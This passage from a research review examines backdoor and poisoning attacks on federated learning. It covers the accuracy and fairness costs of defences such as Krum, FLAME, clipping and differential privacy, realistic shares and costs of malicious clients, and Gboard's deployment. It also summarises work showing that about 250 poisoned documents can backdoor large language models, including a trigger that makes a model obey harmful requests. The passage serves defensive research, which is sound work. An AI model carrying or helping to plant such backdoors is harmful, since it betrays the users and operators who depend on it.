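Wang and colleagues tested whether Krum and Multi-Krum reject honest clients whose data are unusual. They divided photographs of one airline's planes between the attacker, who labelled them as trucks, and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of these clients, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest clients took part in the same round and their updates were similar.

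In a second test, 90 clients had similar data, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of another airline's planes. Wang and colleagues measured fairness as

accuracy on the worst-served client's data / accuracy on the best-served client's data

A ratio of 1 means the model works equally well for everyone, while accuracies of 60 and 90 percent give a ratio of 0.67. Krum kept out the backdoor, but it also excluded the honest client with the extra photographs of planes. The model then did poorly on those planes, and the ratio was worse than without a defence, when the model learned from both that client and the attacker.

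Part of this effect may come from Krum selecting only one update per round, rather than from the unusual data. Even if Krum chose at random from 90 clients, this client would have only about a 43 percent chance of being picked at least once in 50 rounds. The first test is stronger evidence, because Krum selected none of the ten honest clients with unusual images but did select others.

Adding noise also reduced accuracy most on the unusual cases. As Wang and colleagues added more noise, accuracy fell faster on the airline's planes than on ordinary planes.

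Rejecting updates from unusual honest clients can also help the attacker, because those clients' correctly labelled examples weaken backdoors on rare inputs. Without these examples, training corrects less of the effect of any poisoned update the server accepts, so the attacker may need fewer poisoned updates.

### Whether newer defences have eased the trade-off

Papers from 2026 still describe the trade-off as unsolved. *FAROS* states that existing defences often unavoidably harm main-task performance. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which builds a defence into a blockchain, reports that rules without robust aggregation were the most accurate and describes this result as expected. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, reports that standard robust rules did not stop strong targeted backdoors. It also cites earlier evidence that client-level differential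 privacy limits these backdoors but also reduces accuracy.

*Secure-CHG* (2026) appears to avoid the trade-off. With its defence, the backdoor succeeded 9 percent of the time and clean accuracy was 48 percent, compared with 23 and 43 percent under plain averaging. But these figures all come from runs under attack, so they don't show how the defence affects clean accuracy when nobody attacks. The attack was also weak even under plain averaging, and clean accuracy below 50 percent leaves much room for improvement from other causes.

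Fenaux and colleagues ran a harder test in which eight of 20 clients attacked with full information. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for each rule, alone and with fine-tuning on clean data to repair the model.

| Aggregation rule | Success, rule alone | Clean accuracy, rule alone | Success with repair | Clean accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 84.6% | 98.7% | 82.2% |
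| Multi-Metrics | 99.3% | 78.6% | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 79.9% | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 98.3% | 80.1% | 13.7% | 74.9% |

The three combinations that withstood the attack had clean accuracies 5 to 10 points lower than plain averaging under the same attack. Fenaux and colleagues call this loss minimal. Shejwalkar and colleagues are stricter, and considered the 5.5 points lost by Bulyan, another robust rule, an obstacle to using it in a real product. By that standard, the combinations with Krum and FLAME would lose too much accuracy, and the one with Multi-Metrics would be borderline.

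Among the three combinations, those that gave more protection had lower clean accuracy. The order was the same when clients had uneven data, with attack success rates of 38, 20 and 13 percent and clean accuracies of 74, 73 and 70 percent. On handwritten digits, all three had a clean accuracy of almost 98 percent. Recent defences can therefore withstand far more malicious clients than older ones, but they still reduce clean accuracy on tasks harder than recognising digits.

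The detectors that reduced accuracy less in Dao and colleagues' benchmark were less useful. FLAME and DeepSight, which both look for clusters of suspicious updates, lowered accuracy by only one or two points without an attack, even though their false alarm rates in rounds without malicious clients were 39 percent and 26 percent, respectively. But with 10 percent of clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded 84 percent of the time against FLAME and 68 percent against DeepSight, more often than under plain averaging.

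A defence may lose less clean accuracy if it protects only the part of the model under attack. Yoo and Kwak took the median only in the embedding layer and averaged everything else. This blocked the rare-word backdoor at low malicious shares, but they report that aggregation took four to five times as long. The large accuracy loss that Dao and colleagues found came from taking the median over the whole model. The narrower defence would do nothing against a backdoor in other layers, so the operator has to guess correctly which layers the attacker will target.

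### Reporting a threshold with its accuracy cost

The minimum share of malicious clients depends on how much clean accuracy the attacker and the operator are each willing to lose. In the same system, it can be below 1 percent if the operator accepts no loss and much higher if the operator accepts a loss of several points. A complete result would give the smallest share that reaches a success rate *s* when the server's defense lowers clean accuracy by at most *d* points and the attack lowers it by at most another *a* points.

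Researchers could measure this in three steps:

1. Train the model without an attacker, once with plain averaging and once with the defence. Make the defence as strict as possible while keeping the loss within d.
2. Attack the tuned defence at several malicious shares, including some that are too low to work.
3. For each share, report the backdoor success rate and the change in clean accuracy from the run with the defence but no attacker, both overall and for the worst-served clients. Count the attack as successful only if success reaches s and the overall loss stays within a.

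Existing studies contain parts of this procedure. Yoo and Kwak tuned clipping and noise so that neither lowered clean accuracy, reasoning that an operator would not want to sacrifice it. Dao and colleagues measured each defence's accuracy in a separate run without attackers, which separates the accuracy lost to the defence from the damage done by the attack. Wang and colleagues' fairness ratio could account for the worst-served clients.

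In this form, Yoo and Kwak's result for clipping would be that, with d set to zero, 1 percent of clients achieved nearly the same final success rate as without clipping. Their result for Multi-Krum would be that it lowered accuracy by about 7 points and prevented the backdoor as long as fewer than 10 percent of clients were malicious. An operator could then decide whether the extra protection is worth the lost accuracy.

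## Studies at the scale of deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far simulated between ten and a few thousand clients, while deployed federated systems can have millions. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that this gap had led researchers to exaggerate the danger of poisoning. The attacks they reviewed assumed an attacker could control up to 25 percent of the clients. For an app such as Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would be up to 250 million Android devices.

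### How large a share is realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum share of malicious clients at 0.1 percent for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. They base these limits on surveys and discussions with specialists, and their main argument is economic. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into their operating systems, rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and employ engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with each new version of the app. A team with those skills and devices could make money more directly from advertising fraud, stolen logins or ransomware. Someone able to control 10 percent or more of clients, such as an insider at the app's maker, would probably also control the server and not need malicious clients.

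This is a strong argument against 25 percent, but it doesn't establish a limit as low as 0.01 percent. Other papers that aim for realism chose values 100 to 1,000 times higher. Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, accept up to 5 percent for data poisoning and 1 percent for model poisoning. Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024), in *BadSampler*, allow up to 10 percent. Dao and colleagues say their attacker controls a small fraction of the clients, which they set at 10 percent.

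A billion installations also overstates the number of devices available to train any one model. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that Google trains separate models for different languages and regions, and estimates that between 0.8 million and 16.6 million devices are available for each. The table shows how many malicious devices each share would represent.

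| Population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gboard population, 0.8 million | 80 | 800 | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| Largest Gboard population, 16.6 million | 1,660 | 16,600 | 166,000 | 4.15 million |
| All installations, 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 250 million |

In a population of a billion devices, even 0.1 percent is a million, more than most attackers could control. In the smallest Gboard population, 0.1 percent is 800 devices, although the attacker would need devices with the right language and location.

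### Tests with up to 34,000 clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three tasks: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and shoppers' purchase records. For FEMNIST, they split the data from each of 3,400 writers into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. The table shows their results under plain averaging and adds the expected number of poisoned updates.

| Task | Clients (per round) | Rounds | Accuracy without attack | With 0.1% data poisoning | With 0.01% model poisoning | Expected poisoned updates at 0.01% |
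|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 2.5 |
| Purchases | 5,000 (25) | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% | 1.3 |

These accuracies come from the paper's introduction. The figures in its results section differ for the FEMNIST attacks, with accuracy losses of about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning. The CIFAR-10 result for 0.01 percent also can't correspond to a whole number of clients, because 0.01 percent of 1,000 is 0.1.

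Accuracy fell less with robust aggregation rules, by under one point in most settings even when 1 percent of clients were malicious. Norm clipping protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, with much less computation. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients malicious, the attack had no effect under Multi-Krum or trimmed mean and lowered accuracy by less than 5 points under norm clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences with low computing requirements are enough to protect production systems from untargeted attacks.

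Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for plain averaging depend on how they measured accuracy. Their model-poisoning attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, which ruins the model as soon as the server picks a malicious client. But they report the highest accuracy in any round, including the rounds before that happened. On FEMNIST, with 0.01 percent malicious clients, the server would first pick one after about 200 rounds on average, and the model could already be fairly accurate by then. Reporting the highest accuracy makes sense if the operator saves earlier versions of the model and restores the best one after an obvious attack. A backdoor causes no obvious drop in accuracy, so the most accurate version may contain it.

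They attribute the robustness of plain averaging to client sampling, since most rounds include no malicious clients when the malicious share is this low. That is true of rounds with 25 or 50 clients, but Xu and colleagues used at least 6,500 clients per round. At that size, a malicious share of 0.01 percent would put at least one malicious client in 48 percent of rounds, compared with 0.5 percent of rounds in the FEMNIST test. At 0.1 percent, almost every round would include several. Sampling alone would give a system like Gboard little protection, so the system's safety would depend on how the server limits each update.

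### Whether the conclusion applies to backdoors

The conclusion does not extend to backdoors under plain averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor reached a 50 percent success rate with eight malicious clients among about 80,000. That is 0.01 percent, exactly the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, and the population was more than twice the size of their largest. Shejwalkar and colleagues also acknowledge in their appendix that simply mislabelling training data can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, but has no effect on overall accuracy even without a defence.

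Whether norm clipping stops a backdoor depends on the backdoor. Sun and colleagues used clipping to stop a backdoor on handwritten digits when 3.3 percent of clients were malicious, so 0.01 percent would have been harmless in that case. But clipping barely weakened Yoo and Kwak's rare-word backdoor with 1 percent malicious clients. Nobody has shown that this backdoor would survive clipping at 0.01 percent in a population of millions, so the result doesn't prove that Gboard is vulnerable. It does show that an operator can't use a test of overall accuracy to establish that a model is safe from backdoors.

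Bi and colleagues trained a filter for spam text messages and found that data poisoning by up to 5 percent of clients lowered its accuracy by at most 0.14 points. Model poisoning by up to 1 percent of clients lowered it by at most 1.52 points, or 0.09 with trimmed mean aggregation. These attacks were also untargeted, so the results don't show whether an attacker could make the filter let through every message that contains a trigger.

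Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors directly under more realistic conditions. The server picked clients at random, 1 to 10 percent of them were malicious, and attackers could not scale up their updates. Clients also had uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections. Chen and colleagues measured the average backdoor success rate over the last tenth of training, so that a brief peak would not count as success.

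Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10 and on two text-classification tasks, film reviews and news articles. Most attacks did much worse on tables of hospital and purchase records than under ideal conditions. An attack based on rare inputs remained effective on the hospital records. A distributed attack on the purchase records reached a high success rate at one tested proportion of malicious clients, but accuracy on clean inputs collapsed, so an operator would have noticed.

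In many of the tests, the attack's success rate rose and fell as the share of malicious clients increased. An attack that works at one share may therefore fail at a higher one, and a single successful run is weak evidence of the minimum share needed. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised experiments overstate the risk, though their text results suggest a smaller overstatement for language tasks.

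Despite the paper's title, the simulation had only 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The lowest malicious share tested was therefore one client, or 1 percent. The experiments show how random participation and unreliable devices affect a backdoor, but they provide little evidence about shares of 0.1 or 0.01 percent.

### The cost of fake and compromised clients

The share of clients an attacker can control also depends on the cost of each malicious client. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of compromised clients with that of fake ones. Fake clients are much cheaper because one computer can imitate many phones. But they have no real users' data, which makes it harder to produce updates that resemble those of honest clients.

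The cost model is based on devices such as traffic cameras and routers, which criminals already hijack in large numbers. It assumes that control of one device costs $1 and that 1 percent of the devices run the app under attack. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients with real data therefore has to buy control of 10,000 devices, for $10,000. An attacker who wants 100 fake clients can use any 100 devices, for $100.

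Mozaffari and colleagues also propose a hybrid attack. The attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to fake clients. The table shows how much accuracy the attack removes on CIFAR-10. In each case, 10 percent of clients are malicious, and there are about 1,000 honest clients or slightly fewer.

| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy lost with the median | Accuracy lost with Multi-Krum |
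|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 27.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 42.5 points | 35.2 points |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 42.6 points | 47.8 points |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43.0 points | 49.3 points |

With five compromised clients, the hybrid attack did almost as much damage as 100 compromised clients at a twentieth of the price. Multi-Krum stopped the attack that used only fake clients but not the hybrid attack. The comparison between attacks is more reliable than the dollar amounts, which rest on assumed prices. Phones might cost more to hijack than cameras, but a larger share of them would be useful if the target were a popular app.

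These attacks were also untargeted. Fake clients may be even more useful for planting a backdoor, because the attacker supplies the triggered examples and needs ordinary data mainly to preserve clean accuracy. For a language model, public text might be good enough as the ordinary data.

At the prices in these two papers, 800 malicious clients, or 0.1 percent of the smallest Gboard population, would cost $800 if they were fake, $20,000 if the attacker bought phones, and $80,000 if the attacker had to search for suitable hijacked devices. A million clients would cost $1 million, $25 million and $100 million, respectively. The purchase price alone would therefore not rule out an attack on a small language population, though it excludes the engineers and the work of avoiding detection.

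Client authentication blocks the easiest way to get malicious clients into a system, which is to create fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system checks whether each client is genuine, for example with Android's SafetyNet service. They argue that an operator who cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that attackers cannot add large numbers of fake clients to systems such as Gboard or Siri, but think that applications built on third-party software may be vulnerable.

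Authentication makes each malicious client harder to obtain but doesn't change how many the attack needs. It also can't verify the training data, since a genuine phone running the genuine app will train on whatever its user types. An attacker with real phones running unmodified software is limited to data poisoning, which took at least 50 times as many clients as model poisoning in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test.

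Authentication matters less between organisations because they know their partners. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in this setting because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. They also simulated 50 organisations whose users supplied poisoned data, and found no effect on accuracy. But an attacker who took over one of 50 organisations would control 2 percent of the clients in every round.

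### Share or absolute number as the population grows

If the population grows from one million clients to ten million, an attacker may need ten times as many malicious clients or the same number as before, depending on the aggregation rule and on whether the server also picks more clients per round.

Each malicious client sends mT/N poisoned updates on average, where m is the number of clients per round, T is the number of rounds and N is the number of devices in the population. In Gboard, with 6,500 clients per round and 3,000 rounds, the average is about 24 updates per device in the smallest population and 1.2 in the largest. For the model for Spanish in Spain, with 4.21 million devices, the average is 4.6. Ten malicious devices, 0.0002 percent of that population, would send about 46 poisoned updates. Gboard makes each device wait before taking part again, but the wait for this model was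 short enough to allow about ten updates per device.

Under plain averaging, 46 scaled-up updates would be more than enough for many of the backdoors described earlier. With clipping, however, each update can move the average by at most 1/6,500 of the clipping bound, so all 46 together can move the model by at most 0.7 percent of the bound. Even if server momentum multiplied this by ten, they would move the model at most 7 percent as far as a single clipped update could if it were not averaged with any others.

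The table shows how many malicious clients an attacker would need after the population grows tenfold, if the number of rounds stays the same.

| Server's rule | Same number of clients per round | Ten times as many clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, attacker scales up updates | 10 times as many | The same number |
| Norm clipping | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

With clipping, the attacker's success depends on the share of clients that are malicious, because larger rounds include malicious clients more often but dilute their updates to the same degree. Under plain averaging, it depends on the absolute number of malicious clients if the server selects a constant fraction of the population. This simple calculation leaves out forgetting, which would also weaken the backdoor during long gaps between poisoned updates.

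Research on centrally trained language models suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

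Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, while increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Because the batch size was constant, the larger dataset also added many more training steps on clean data between poisoned examples, but this did little to weaken the backdoor.

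A poisoned document is more like a poisoned update than a malicious client. Central training goes through the whole dataset, so the model trains on every poisoned document, however much clean text there is. A federated server with fixed m and T reaches a smaller fraction of the clients as the population grows. The two cases become similar if the number of rounds grows with the population. With ten times as many clients and ten times as many rounds, a fixed number of malicious clients would send as many poisoned updates as before. If the server clips updates and keeps m fixed, those updates could also move the model just as far in total.

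Even then, the backdoor would have to survive longer periods of honest training. In Neves's federated test, a next-word backdoor disappeared within 100 rounds. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether any would survive the safety training that a chatbot normally receives. Their smallest model is nearly 100 times the size of the largest Gboard model, which has 6.4 million parameters. None of the federated studies cited here tests whether a constant number of malicious clients is enough as the population grows, but the near-constant result is a reason to run that experiment.

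### Evidence from systems in use

Gboard is the best-documented deployed federated system for language models. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google introduced a Spanish next-word model with a formal differential-privacy guarantee in February 2022. A year later it was using models with such guarantees in ten languages and regional variants to predict words, complete phrases and choose between possible corrections. Google now requires differential privacy for all new Gboard language models trained with federated learning.

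Differential privacy relies on clipping and noise. The noise often ruined the model in small experiments, but it does much less damage when each round includes many clients. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 clients at a noise setting of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 clients at a setting of 7. The larger rounds gave similar or slightly better accuracy because the average update contains about the same amount of noise in both cases (the noise setting divided by the number of clients is about 0.0011). Each client's contribution to that average is only a thirteenth as large in the larger rounds, so a malicious client is much harder to distinguish from the noise.

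Google chose these settings for privacy, and they protect less well against a group of attackers. The guarantee is a number, ρ, that limits how much one device's data can affect the finished model. Smaller values are stricter, and the Spanish model's was 0.81. A standard property of this measure is that the value for a group of k devices is k²ρ, so for 100 devices it is 8,100, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. The privacy guarantee therefore does not rule out a backdoor planted by 100 devices, though this doesn't show that they could plant one.

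The guarantee also holds only if clients follow the protocol. In Xu and colleagues' published algorithms, each phone clips its own update, a step that a malicious client could skip. Two of the Gboard models also used secure aggregation, so the server could not check whether phones had clipped their updates. For those models, clipping protects against malicious clients only if they cannot run modified software.

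Other operators may have weaker protection. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for building or simulating federated systems, and only three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Twelve support differential privacy, so an operator could still limit each client's influence. The defenses operators use may differ from those the platforms offer.

None of the studies cited here reports a backdoor attack on a deployed federated system. This is consistent with Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that criminals have more profitable uses for hijacked phones. But it is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor is hard to notice until someone uses the trigger, and a company that discovered an attack might keep it secret. The lack of reports also doesn't show how many clients an attack would need. Estimating that would require a documented attempt with a known number of malicious clients.
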